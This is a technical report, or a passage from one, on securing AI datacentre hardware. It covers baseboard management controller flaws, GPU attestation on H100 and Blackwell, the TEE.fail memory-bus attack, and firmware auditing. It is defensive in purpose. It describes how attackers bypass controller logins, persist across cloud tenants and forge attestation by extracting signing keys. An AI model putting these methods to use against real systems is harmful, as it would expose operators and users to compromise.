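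Attacks can also come from the server itself. Moore counts five connections between server and controller, and neither side checks the other's identity on any of them. Software with administrator rights on the server can use one of them, the KCS interface, to add a controller account or reflash the controller without a controller password. On two older ASPEED chips, other connections let the server read and write all of the controller's memory unless the firmware switches them off. Researchers disclosed that problem in January 2019, but manufacturers kept shipping affected parts for years.

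### NVIDIA's attack on a common controller firmware

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes what the company's attack team found in controller firmware from AMI, which many server makers use. The team worked from a firmware image without source code. It found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits.

The first weakness was in IPMI, an old protocol for managing servers remotely. When someone starts to log in, the controller replies with a value calculated from the account's password before the person has proved they know it. An attacker can save that value and test guesses against it on another computer, where no lockout applies. This flaw has been public since 2013. The attacker needs a valid username, but the AMI firmware stopped comparing names at the first wrong letter, so its response time revealed how many letters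 of a guess were right up to that point.

Another bug let an attacker run code on the controller without logging in. The firmware lacked protections that are standard on PCs, such as loading programs at unpredictable memory addresses, and the team found the exploit easy to write.

From the controller, the team used the remote console to change the bootloader's settings and open a command line on the server without a password. It also found an interface that let the controller write to the server's flash chip, and used it to turn off UEFI Secure Boot. The manufacturer's signature doesn't cover that setting, so an intruder on the controller can do a lot of damage without forging any firmware.

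AMI fixed the flaws. The study covered one firmware package, and NVIDIA did not say which of the exploits worked on its own servers.

### CVE-2024-54085 and the US list of exploited flaws

The best-known flaw in a management controller is in how AMI's MegaRAC firmware handles Redfish, the web-based successor to IPMI. MegaRAC can let the server it is attached to skip the login. It identified that server by an address in the request itself, which any sender could forge, so an attacker on the network could create an administrator account.

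Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* disclosed a flaw in AMI's management controller firmware in March 2025 and rated its severity 10, the maximum. AMI had fixed a very similar flaw in 2023. Eclypsium confirmed the new one on the HPE Cray XD670, a server for eight NVIDIA GPUs, running the latest firmware then available. It warned that an intruder could make servers restart endlessly and send the same commands to other controllers on the network. It also listed physical damage from excess voltage as a possibility, but had not demonstrated it.

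Eclypsium knew of no attacks at the time. On 25 June 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, citing evidence of active exploitation but not naming attackers or victims (CISA, 2025). Federal agencies had until 16 July to fix or retire affected controllers, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*.

Eclypsium's *A Historic First* notes that no controller flaw had been on the list before, but attackers had already exploited others. Moore's timeline includes attacks through an HPE controller flaw from 2017 and ransomware that spread through controllers in 2018, and iLOBleed came to light in 2021.

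### The extra controllers on GPU boards

The HMC on an NVIDIA GPU tray monitors the GPUs and updates their firmware, on commands from the main controller. Tenable's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) describes a flaw in the HMC for Hopper GPUs such as the H100. The flaw could let an administrator of the main controller become an administrator of the HMC, who might then run code on it or tamper with data. NVIDIA fixed the flaw, which scored 8.1 out of 10 for severity, together with a second HMC flaw.

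heise online's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable* points out that the attacker must already have administrator access to the main controller. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because CVE-2024-54085, disclosed the same month, gave attackers that access without a password on servers with vulnerable AMI firmware. There is no public evidence that anyone combined the two.

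Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) lists three flaws in the satellite management controller of AMD's MI300X accelerators. A privileged user could exploit two of them to crash the controller's services and the third to delete files. The flaws threaten a training run's uptime more than the secrecy of its weights. The fix for Supermicro's eight-GPU server came in a GPU firmware bundle, so an operator who updated only the main board would have missed it.

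Neither company's advisory describes a way to bypass the GPU's own signature checks. An attacker who compromised one of these controllers could still interfere with updates or try to install old signed firmware.

Attacks can also travel from a component to the main controller. The controller requests a description from each network card, power supply and GPU board, and Moore found code that accepted the lengths in their replies without proper checks, which a counterfeit part could exploit.

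### runZero's scans and the OpenBMC flaws

Moore's team probed 170,869 internet addresses that seemed to belong to management devices and compared the results with a sample of devices inside the networks of runZero's customers. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet and 120,000 devices found on internal networks, though the totals in Moore's slides differ slightly. Kerner reports that some of the affected machines held a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware and had a web login with no password.

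The team also used AI models to help examine firmware from 40 manufacturers, and confirmed 123 flaws. Most can be exploited only after logging in, but Moore found four chains of flaws, in three manufacturers' software, that give an attacker administrator access without a password. Getting from administrator access to the controller's firmware was harder, and reaching the server's memory was harder still.

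In September 2026, the runZero blog post *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in the IPMI code of OpenBMC, the open-source firmware on which many newer controllers are based. The flaws let an attacker bypass the login and gain extra privileges. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) lists NVIDIA and H3C among the companies with affected OpenBMC-based products.

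TechSpot describes two kinds of flaw in the IPMI code of several manufacturers. In one, sending the login messages in the wrong order skips a check. In the other, the controller verifies a packet only if the packet's header marks it for verification. The sender controls the information the check depends on, as in MegaRAC's Redfish code and Supermicro's signature tables.

### What an exposure count shows

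An exposure count is the number of addresses that answered a particular probe on a particular day, and it varies widely with the method. Mitchell (2026), in *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*, reports a July count by the company Lava that is less than half of runZero's. But Lava found nearly 25,000 controllers that gave out password-derived data, close to Moore's 24,129. The two teams probably agree about IPMI and differ on what else to include. TechSpot's figure of up to 75,000 controllers vulnerable to the same leak presumably includes many where the scan detected no leak.

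Another complication is that Moore classified 22% of the devices that answered on the internet as honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. He included them in the total when calculating percentages, and the internal sample had none.

| Devices an attacker could exploit without credentials | Internet | Internet, without decoys (estimate) | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|---|
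| Through flaws already known | 2.0% | 2.5% | 8.3% |
| Including the new findings | 22.9% | 29% | 29.2% |

Moore argues that internet figures suffer from survivor bias, because attackers soon break controllers with easily exploited flaws or owners remove them. The adjusted figures fit this explanation well. Known flaws are about three times as common on internal networks, where fewer attackers have looked. Including the new flaws, which nobody had yet had a reason to remove, brings internal and internet-facing controllers to about the same rate. The comparison is rough because runZero's customers are not a random sample of companies.

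A count of controllers on the internet can't show how many have been compromised, and often can't show which firmware they run. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) found 4,110 devices that appeared to run MegaRAC, but could not tell which had the fix for CVE-2024-54085. Moore's team could identify the server behind only 2,758 of 87,735 controllers, or about 3%, so nobody knows how many of them manage GPUs. An AI company with no controllers on the internet may still have thousands that any compromised machine in its data centre can reach.

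### Cloudborne: a change that outlived a tenancy

A customer who rents a whole server from a "bare-metal" cloud can also use its KCS interface, if the provider has left it open. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro Servers Can Be Easily Backdoored After All* describes a 2019 test in which Eclypsium rented a server from IBM, changed the controller's firmware and returned the server. When Eclypsium's researchers later managed to rent the same server again, the change was still there.

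The researchers had flipped a harmless bit in the firmware that they could recognise later, though Tom's Hardware calls this change a backdoor. They had also added a controller account. IBM's clean-up removed the account but left the flipped bit, so IBM was resetting the accounts but not the firmware. IBM responded by reflashing every controller before the next customer used it, even if it reported current firmware, and by erasing the controllers' logs and changing their passwords.

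Other providers have taken similar steps. Oracle says its cloud uses separate hardware to wipe and reinstall server firmware between customers. Moore reports that bare-metal providers also disable the KCS interface. Practice at smaller GPU clouds is less clear, so a customer should ask which controllers the provider reflashes and whether the reflash relies on the old firmware.

The provider's own software can restore a user's access to the management controller. In July 2026, OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) disclosed a flaw in Ironic, a tool that many operators use to set up physical servers. A user with permission to deploy a server through Ironic could send raw commands to its controller. Closing the KCS interface wouldn't have blocked these commands, because they came from the provider's side.

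### The procedure, in order

1. List every controller, including those on GPU trays and network cards, with its firmware version and an owner. Operators can't patch or isolate a controller they don't know about, and InfoQ warns that responsibility often falls between the infrastructure and security teams. Moore's free scanner, OOBscan, can help. The list has failed if a scan finds a controller that isn't on it, or if nobody can say who would install its next update.

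2. Put the controllers on a separate management network, using dedicated ports, and let administrators in only through a VPN or a similar gateway. This protects against flaws that nobody has published yet. Moore recommends a separate virtual network for each controller, because an intruder on one could otherwise attack its neighbours. To test the separation, try to reach a controller from an ordinary server, and from another controller's network. Any answer means that it has failed. Operators should also watch for a controller's hardware address on a production switch, since a single command can move some controllers to the shared port.

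3. Give each controller its own username and a long random password. HPE's older factory passwords have eight digits, so there are only 100 million of them. At a billion guesses a second, an attacker who has captured the login value needs a tenth of a second to try them all. Eight characters from a set of 34 would take half an hour, and sixteen random letters and digits more than a trillion years. Passwords must also differ between machines, because IPMI requires the controller to store them in recoverable form, so an intruder on one controller can read its passwords. Moore found 694 HPE controllers in 84 organisations still using the factory password, only six of them on the internet. Operators can try to crack their own controllers' passwords, and any success is a sign of failure.

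4. Turn off IPMI and use Redfish. The IPMI specification requires the password leak, so no update can remove it without breaking the standard. Some deployment tools still need IPMI, and operators should replace or reconfigure those first. Redfish has serious bugs of its own, including CVE-2024-54085, so the network restrictions still matter. If a controller answers on port 623, IPMI is still on, or something has turned it back on. It's worth repeating this check after every update or factory reset.

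5. Restrict the interface between the server and its controller. Otherwise, anyone who takes over the operating system can take over the controller too. Moore suggests disabling KCS and blocking the drivers that use it. On a rented server, only the first is much use, because a customer with administrator rights can load the drivers again. The provider also has to disable the memory connections on older ASPEED chips. The restriction has failed if an administrator on a test server can list or add controller accounts without a controller password.

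6. Send the controllers' logs to a separate system and set alerts for new accounts, logins at odd times, and changes to firmware or settings. Security software on the server can't see inside the controller, and an intruder there can erase its local logs. Capturing a password value doesn't create a failed login, so operators need to monitor traffic on the management network as well. A simple test is to create a harmless account and wait for the alert. If none arrives, or if a controller has stopped sending logs and nobody has noticed, the monitoring isn't working.

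7. Reflash all the controllers between tenants, and reset their settings and passwords. A compromised controller can fake an ordinary update, so the provider should write the image through separate hardware where the server allows it. The settings matter as much as the code. On about four generations of hardware, Moore found that a hostile configuration backup, which the controller accepted without a signature, could plant code that survived a factory reset. A provider can check its clean-up by repeating the Cloudborne experiment: rent a server as an ordinary customer, leave a harmless mark in the controller's firmware and another in its settings, return the server and look for both. If either mark is still there, so could be anything an earlier customer left.

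## Proving to others what firmware is running

A cloud provider can reflash every controller between tenants, but a customer can't see whether it did and can't rely on the version numbers that the firmware itself reports. Attestation provides better evidence by giving the customer a signed report of the firmware that a device started with. The customer can trust this report only if later code can't rewrite the device's start-up record and hostile firmware can't use the device's signing key.

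The customer usually passes the report to a verifier, a program or service that checks it against certificates, reference values and the customer's policy. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes this process for confidential AI systems.

### Extending a register

A server usually keeps the hashes from measured boot, called measurements, in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with a set of special registers. Software can't write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only "extend" them, which means that the TPM joins the old value to the new measurement, hashes the two together and stores the result:

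new value = hash(old value, measurement)

The register starts at zero, and only a restart sets it back to zero.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a simple rule instead: multiply the old value by 7, add the measurement, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. Suppose the four stages of a server's start-up have the measurements 12, 45, 30 and 8, and an attacker alters the second stage so that its measurement becomes 46.

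| Stage | Genuine measurement | Register | Measurement after the attack | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early start-up code | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Main UEFI firmware | 45 | 32 | 46 | 33 |
| Bootloader | 30 | 60 | 30 | 67 |
| Operating system kernel | 8 | 40 | 8 | 89 |

The genuine value, 32, comes from 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, minus 97. The attacker changed only one stage, but every later register value also differs, so a verifier who expects 40 and receives 89 knows that something changed.

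The altered firmware measures the bootloader, so it could try to hide the change by recording a false measurement. If it recorded 23 instead of 30, the register would return to 60 and the final value would be 40 again. This works only because the stand-in rule is simple arithmetic. With SHA-384, finding a false measurement that restores the register would take about 2^384 attempts. The altered firmware also can't erase its own measurement, because the previous stage recorded it before the altered code ran. Nothing measures the first stage, so it has to be a root of trust.

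The verifier can't tell from the final value which stage changed, so the machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log and checks that the result matches the signed register value. The log can sit in ordinary memory because if an attacker edits it, the result will no longer match.

### Deriving a key from a secret and a measurement

Many small chips have no TPM. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, designed a cheaper method called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), which builds the measurement into the signing key:

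1. The boot ROM reads a secret number from the fuses. Each chip has a different one.
2. It hashes the first updatable stage of firmware.
3. It puts the secret and the hash through a one-way function, which produces a new secret.
4. It blocks access to the fuses until the next restart and gives the firmware only the new secret.
5. The firmware uses the new secret to make a key pair, and can repeat the process for the stage after it.

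Changing one bit of the firmware makes the chip derive an unrelated key, so the altered firmware can't sign with the genuine firmware's key.

A legitimate update also changes the key, so the manufacturer needs a permanent identity key that can certify each new one. An operator who keeps a list of known devices should therefore record the identity certificates rather than the derived keys. Changing the key also helps if a bug leaks the derived secret, because the corrected firmware gets a new one, but a thief can keep using the old key until verifiers stop accepting the old version.

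### The random number and the signed report

An attacker could save a genuine report, install hostile firmware and then send the old report. To prevent this, the verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, with each request. The device includes the nonce in the report with its measurements and signs them together. With a 32-byte nonce, there is practically no chance that an old report contains the right one.

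The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard for such exchanges between the parts of a computer. It defines how one part requests another's certificates and measurements, and how the two establish keys for an encrypted session. On the H100, according to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's driver starts an SPDM session with the GPU System Processor. The two establish a master secret and derive 44 keys from it to protect the different kinds of traffic between the CPU and the GPU.

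### One H100 attestation, step by step

NVIDIA GPUs offer confidential computing only together with a processor that supports it, such as one with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's equivalent, TDX. The customer's software runs in a protected virtual machine, and the verifier can run there too. Gu and colleagues traced what happens:

1. At start-up, the GPU derives its attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. It signs a certificate for this key with the identity key in its fuses.
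2. The verifier collects the chain of five certificates, two from the GPU itself and three from the driver, and checks the signatures against its own copy of the root.
3. It asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
4. It requests the attestation report and checks the signature with the attestation certificate. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of one component or group of settings.
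5. It reads two identifiers from the report, one for the driver version and one for the VBIOS version. It downloads the matching Reference Integrity Manifests, which are signed lists of reference values, and checks them against a separate chain of certificates.
6. It compares the measurements in the report with the values that the manifests allow. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

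If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its "ready" state and send it work. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a stricter process, in which the GPU releases its session keys only after the chain passes. Gu and colleagues describe the driver and the GPU agreeing on the keys earlier, while the GPU is starting, and leaving the user to decide what to do with the result. The H100 may therefore accept work even if nobody runs the check.

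In step 5, the version that the GPU reports determines which manifest the verifier downloads, so a GPU with old, vulnerable firmware would presumably match the old manifest unless NVIDIA had revoked it. The customer's policy should therefore set a minimum version as well as requiring a match.

### Security findings on the H100

Gu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker who controls the host server can interfere with a GPU that has passed attestation. The attacker can see the "staging buffers", areas of ordinary memory that carry all data between the protected virtual machine and the GPU. NVIDIA encrypts or signs most, but not all, of this data.

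| Traffic | What a hostile host could see or change | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | It can read the queue's headers, and might reorder, repeat or drop commands | The contents are encrypted |
| Memory transfers through that processor | It can tell large transfers from small ones by their timing | The contents are encrypted |
| Error messages from the GPU | It can see when a new one arrives | Errors are rare and their contents encrypted |
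| Set-up of memory shared by processor and GPU | It might point the GPU to a different list of commands | The GPU's security processor checks each command's signature |
| Erasing of GPU memory | It can watch the commands and tamper with the signal that the job is done | The erase commands are signed |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs | Unknown, because the software is closed | Unknown |

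The command queue is easy to find. Its address table begins with the table's own address, so an attacker can scan memory one page at a time until a page starts with its own address.

Gu and colleagues also tested the firewall that hides the GPU's control registers from the host. They read all 4.2 million positions in the register window. About 8% returned a value with confidential computing off, and 1,042 (0.02%) still did with it on. Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what most of these 1,042 do, and the team asks the company to explain them. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

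These weaknesses leak information about the work and might disturb it, but none exposes the model weights directly. They don't change the attestation result, because an affected GPU is still running the firmware and driver that NVIDIA approved.

NVIDIA's threat model covers an attacker who can control the host's operating system and start-up firmware, reflash the VBIOS, use the management controller, and move GPUs between virtual machines. It excludes denial of service, since whoever runs the host can always switch it off. It also excludes advanced physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the wires or memory inside. The protection fails if an attacker breaks into the virtual machine using the GPU, because that machine holds the keys.

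### Eight GPUs, and the Blackwell generation

Gu and colleagues tested a single GPU, but large models need several, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections and NVSwitch chips. For Hopper GPUs such as the H100, NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe, in which one protected virtual machine uses eight GPUs and four switches. The verifier has to check all twelve devices, plus the main processor's report on the virtual machine.

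Protected PCIe encrypts data between the processor and the GPUs but not between GPUs, because encrypting NVLink traffic would slow Hopper GPUs down too much. Someone who taps an NVLink connection can therefore read intermediate results even when all thirteen reports are valid.

Blackwell GPUs have circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, but the supporting software arrived later than the chips. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes still listed support for confidential computing on only one B200 at a time. A user later confirmed in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that it worked on eight-GPU B200 systems with driver version 590. NVIDIA now lists support for up to eight GPUs on both the B200 and the B300, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the same protection for whole racks of its newer Rubin GPUs.

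NVIDIA also calls Blackwell the first GPU capable of "TEE-I/O", which would let a GPU read a virtual machine's protected memory directly, without the staging buffers. That claim is about the hardware's capability; according to Gu and colleagues, the notes for driver 590 showed both Hopper and Blackwell still using staging buffers. The first Linux support for their replacement arrived in February 2026. A buyer should ask which features work with a particular driver, processor and VBIOS, and then check the answer against a test server's attestation report.

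### What a valid report leaves open

Approved firmware can have bugs, as Caliptra's did, and an attacker who takes over genuine firmware after start-up doesn't change its recorded hash. A second report doesn't reveal the takeover, because it has a new nonce and signature but the same measurements.

The reference values could themselves be wrong. NVIDIA's signature on a manifest proves that the manifest came from NVIDIA, but NVIDIA also writes and signs the firmware. Most of that firmware is closed, so customers can't build it from source code and calculate the hash independently. If a government or an insider made NVIDIA approve a malicious version, the company's systems could publish a matching manifest, and every verifier that relies on that manifest would accept the firmware.

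The attestation report covers firmware and settings but not the model, so it wouldn't reveal whether an operator had loaded altered weights onto a genuine GPU. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) propose hashing the weights on the GPU because a CPU can take several minutes to hash a 100 GB model. Their prototype does the hashing, but linking the result to a hardware-signed report will require future hardware.

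Finally, a valid report may come from a different machine. A dishonest operator can forward the customer's request to a genuine GPU somewhere else and pass back the reply. The nonce doesn't stop this, because the reply is fresh. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that NVIDIA's reports contain nothing about where a GPU is.

The main processor, which *C8s* (2026) calls the "trust anchor", normally prevents forwarding. Its report shows that the virtual machine is running the customer's own software. The customer can trust that software to talk only to a GPU it has checked, over an encrypted session. If an attacker can forge the processor's report, this reasoning no longer holds.

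### TEE.fail

In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik showed how to forge such proof. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory. The team built it with tweezers, a soldering iron and second-hand equipment for less than $1,000. An earlier estimate for a similar set-up was about $170,000.

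Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt the data on these wires deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't decrypt a value but can recognise it when it appears there again. Intel's original SGX used a stronger method, but only for small memories.

The team used this to steal a key while an Intel processor was signing with it. The signature scheme, ECDSA, uses a new one-time secret for every signature. If we leave out the division by a large prime, the formula is s = (h + r × d) / k, where h is the hash of the message, d is the private key, k is the one-time secret, and r and s are the published signature. If h is 5, r is 3, d is 7 and k is 2, then s is 13. Anyone who learns k can solve for d, which in this example is (13 × 2 − 5) / 3 = 7.

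To find k, the team watched the program look up values in a table, because the bits of k determine which entry it reads at each step.

- They changed the server's operating system so that the table ended up on the one memory module they were monitoring. Intel requires at least eight modules for these protections.
- As the program filled the table, they recorded the ciphertext of each entry.
- As the program signed, they matched each ciphertext it read against their recording, which gave them k a few bits at a time. If the program used four bits per step, the table would have 16 entries, and 64 look-ups would reveal a 256-bit secret.

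The team needed only one signature to extract the key that an Intel processor uses to certify its own attestation keys. The processor was in a machine that Intel's service rated fully up to date. With the key, the team could sign reports for completely unprotected virtual machines running on any computer. An attacker needs physical access to only one processor, which can be their own, and can remove the interposer afterwards.

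The team passed NVIDIA's attestation without breaking its keys. They forged the processor's report and attached a genuine GPU report from a different computer. Goodin (2025) explains in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that nothing in the GPU's report ties it to a particular virtual machine. The team then ran a language model's chat interface without protection, and it still passed the checks for NVIDIA's confidential computing. A user of that service would have seen valid signatures from Intel and NVIDIA while the operator read every prompt.

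Researchers extracted a signing key from software inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest EPYC processors. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the host's software, but an interposer reads it directly from the wires.

None of the three companies announced a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and lists Xeon 6, the processor family in the DGX B300, among the affected platforms. Intel told the researchers that no microcode update can change how current processors encrypt memory. A spokesman told Goodin that full protection would significantly raise the cost of ownership. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also says that the attacks fall outside the company's threat model and that AMD plans no mitigation. NVIDIA said that physical controls,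 together with controls such as TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs.

These replies are reasonable for customers of a large cloud company with guarded buildings, where the main worry is a hacked host. They are much less useful to customers who want attestation because they don't trust the operator. Moore of runZero told Goodin he was surprised that Intel and AMD put physical access out of scope "when it's the entire point."

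Customers have a few partial defences. They can accept reports only from a list of processors known to be in secure buildings, which some blockchain services began doing after the disclosure. They can also ask for evidence of where a machine is. *PRA-TLS* (2026) proposes a check for forwarded reports, in which two programs each derive a key that depends on the machine they run on. One encrypts the nonce, and the other can decrypt it only if both are on the same machine. But this check relies on the processor keeping a key secret, and TEE.fail showed that someone with an interposer can extract keys.

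Attestation reports can also be forged without physical access. Tom's Hardware reports a 2026 attack on AMD's EPYC platforms, called Fabricked, in which a malicious host tampers with how the processor routes memory traffic during start-up. The host can then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. The attack worked every time. The companies' exclusion of physical attacks doesn't apply here, so customers need to require the corrected firmware as soon as it is available.

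### Choosing a verifier

According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, customers can check a GPU's report against the manifests with a local verifier on their own machine, or send it to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed token with the result. Intel runs a service that checks the processor's report, forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA and issues one token for both.

NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the remote service. This service is simpler, and an intruder on the customer's server can't tamper with a verifier that runs somewhere else. But customers have to trust NVIDIA with either method, because both use its root certificate and reference values. Using the remote service also reveals to NVIDIA which GPUs a customer is starting and when, and an outage at NVIDIA could stop new jobs.

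For a large operator, the best arrangement is probably a local verifier on separate, well-guarded machines, with copies of NVIDIA's manifests and revocation data. A verifier that runs on the server it is checking is a poor choice unless the main processor's attestation covers the verifier too. An air-gapped network like the one in the SL5 draft can't contact NVIDIA, so its staff would have to import the files by hand and decide how old a revocation list may be. With a month-old list, the verifier would still accept a key that NVIDIA revoked three weeks ago.

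### One stale value in a fleet of 1,000 servers

An operator with 1,000 servers of eight GPUs each might attest every GPU once a day. If it installs a new VBIOS on all of them but forgets to add the new reference value to the verifier's local copy, the next day's checks would raise 8,000 false alarms. Investigating them at ten minutes each would take 1,333 hours, or about 167 working days. Hourly checks would raise 192,000 false alarms a day.

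If the verifier automatically blocks any GPU that fails, all 8,000 GPUs stop, which costs $24,000 an hour at $3 per GPU-hour. To get them running again, the staff may tell the verifier to ignore the record that keeps failing. If one GPU really does have an implant in its VBIOS, its alarm looks the same as the other 7,999 and disappears with them once the verifier ignores that record.

Grouping the alarms by record and reported hash solves most of the problem. In this example, 7,999 GPUs report the same unexpected hash and one reports a different hash, so the operator sees two lines instead of 8,000 alarms and can easily spot the odd GPU. The operator still has to check the common hash against a signed manifest before accepting it, because an attacker who reached the update server could have given every GPU the same malicious firmware. It is better to prevent the flood by adding new reference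 values before an update, testing them on one server, and keeping the old values valid only until the last server has been updated.

### Responding to a mismatch

The operator should first withhold whatever the machine hasn't received yet, such as decryption keys, model weights and users' data, then save the full report and the log before anyone restarts the machine. The next step depends on the kind of failure.

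| Failure | Most likely innocent cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One hash differs on many machines | A reference value is missing or out of date | Get the signed manifest for the new version and compare |
| One hash differs on one machine | The machine missed an update, or somebody changed a setting | Check the maintenance records. If they don't explain it, copy the flash chips and treat the machine as compromised |
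| The signature or nonce is wrong | A software bug, or two replies that got mixed up | Try again once with a new nonce, then isolate the machine |
| A certificate has been revoked | None | Stop using the device and contact the manufacturer |
| The revocation server doesn't answer | A network fault | Use a recent saved answer if policy allows it, otherwise wait |

A verifier should not accept a key when its revocation check gets no answer, because an attacker with a stolen key could then pass by blocking the connection.

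### How often to repeat it

A GPU needs a fresh attestation after every restart, firmware update and repair, and before it receives any key or set of weights. Repeating the check while the machine keeps running has limited use because the start-up measurements stay the same, but it does show that nobody has swapped the GPU or restarted it with different firmware. If such a change is equally likely at any time and the operator checks every 24 hours, it will go unnoticed for 12 hours on average.

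To deal with firmware that an attacker took over while it was running, the operator has to restart the device and then attest it. A full power cycle clears malicious code that exists only in memory, and code that survives on the flash chip has to get past the start-up checks again. Training runs save their progress regularly, so an operator could restart a few servers after each save and cover the whole fleet in a week or two.

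### What the SL5 draft demands of accelerators

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues treat attestation as a basic requirement for any accelerator that handles a company's most valuable models. The accelerator must prove its identity and its firmware to a remote party who doesn't trust the host server at all. Accelerators that work together must authenticate each other directly, without going through the host. Keys must stay in a dedicated secure element that the host can't read. The accelerator itself must control which parts of its memory the host can reach. It must shut the host out before decrypting any data, and encrypt its results before letting the host back in.

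The draft's requirements extend beyond firmware. Every program that runs on the accelerator must have a valid signature, and the operator must verify attestation continuously and keep the results in a log that shows any tampering.

| Demand | NVIDIA's current products |
|---|---|
| A fused identity key and signed start-up measurements | Hopper and Blackwell have both |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Hopper's eight-GPU mode lacks them, Blackwell has them |
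| Memory isolation and code checks that don't depend on the host | On Blackwell, both depend on the main processor's protected environment |
| Protection against harmful sequences of approved operations | None |
| Protection against physical attacks | Outside the threat model |

TEE.fail is a good argument for host independence. It bypassed NVIDIA's attestation by breaking an Intel processor, and the bypass would have been much harder if the GPU had communicated directly with the customer.

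Harmful sequences of approved operations are a less familiar problem. A hostile host might use one approved operation to copy weights into an output area and another to export the output. Each has a valid signature, but together they leak the model. Thiergart and colleagues see two promising solutions. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the main processor from the trusted part of the system and has the accelerator's firmware check that operations run in an approved order. Alternatively, a company can merge many operations into a few large programs and verify that none of them can leak data, alone or in combination. This doesn't require the chip maker's help, but it makes the company's software more complicated.

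The rest depends on the manufacturers. New security hardware takes years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues advise AI companies to press for these features while the chips are still being designed.

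## Auditing the code itself

Firmware with a valid signature and a clean attestation report can still contain a serious bug or a back door, which is code that lets someone who knows about it bypass security. The manufacturer's approval can also remain in force after a flaw is discovered, as it did with the old shim bootloaders. Schneier on Security's *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (2026) notes that at least one of them dated from 2013, and that Secure Boot was trivial to bypass for 13 of its 14 years.

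The table compares the main methods for examining whether firmware is sound, including S.A.F.E., the Open Compute Project's programme of outside reviews.

| Method | What the examiner does | Does it expose a deliberate back door? | Does it expose a binary that doesn't match its source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source review | Reads the code the programmers wrote | Sometimes, unless the back door looks like ordinary code | No |
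| Fuzzing | Feeds a program millions of malformed inputs and watches for crashes | Rarely, because a back door doesn't crash | No |
| Reverse engineering | Works out the program's logic from the binary, the form that the chip runs | Sometimes, with a lot of work | Only with the source to compare it to |
| Component list | Lists the outside software that the firmware contains | No | No |
| Reproducible build | Compiles the source again and compares the result | No, if the back door is in the source | Yes |
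| S.A.F.E. review | Inspects the firmware as an approved outside firm, then publishes a short report | Sometimes | Only if the reviewer rebuilds the firmware |

### Reading and testing the source

A reviewer usually starts where untrusted data enters the program, such as network packets, update files and replies from other devices, and checks how the code handles each value. This is a good way to find logic errors like the one involving Supermicro's forged tables, but firmware is too large to read in full. Binarly converted firmware binaries back into C and counted 7.1 million lines for a laptop's UEFI firmware and 8.9 million for a management controller, compared with 6.5 million for the Linux kernel by the same method. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 20 years to read the laptop's firmware, so reviewers concentrate on the parts an attacker can reach most easily.

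A skilled insider can also write a back door that reviewers overlook. In December 2015, the network equipment company Juniper announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code in the firmware of its NetScreen firewalls. Somebody had added a master password that looked like the template for a debugging message. Somebody had also replaced a constant in the random number generator, which let anyone who knew the secret behind the new constant decrypt private network traffic. Juniper had been shipping the altered constant in official releases since 2012. The surrounding code was unremarkable, and a reviewer can't tell from a number alone whether someone chose it maliciously.

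Fuzzing needs less human attention. A fuzzer runs the code on random variations of valid inputs and keeps any variation that reaches code earlier inputs didn't. Most firmware is written in C, which doesn't stop a program from writing past the end of a block of memory, and fuzzers are very good at finding such errors. But firmware is written for particular hardware, so testers first have to imitate the device or extract part of the code to run on a PC, and they can easily leave out the part with the bug. A fuzzer also detects only visible failures. It would probably have missed the Supermicro flaw, because the controller accepted the forged image without crashing.

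Simple fuzzing is very unlikely to find a back door that opens for a single 64-bit value. At a million guesses a second, finding the value would take about 290,000 years on average. Some fuzzers track the program's comparisons and can find the value much faster, but not if the code compares only a hash of it.

### Examining the binary

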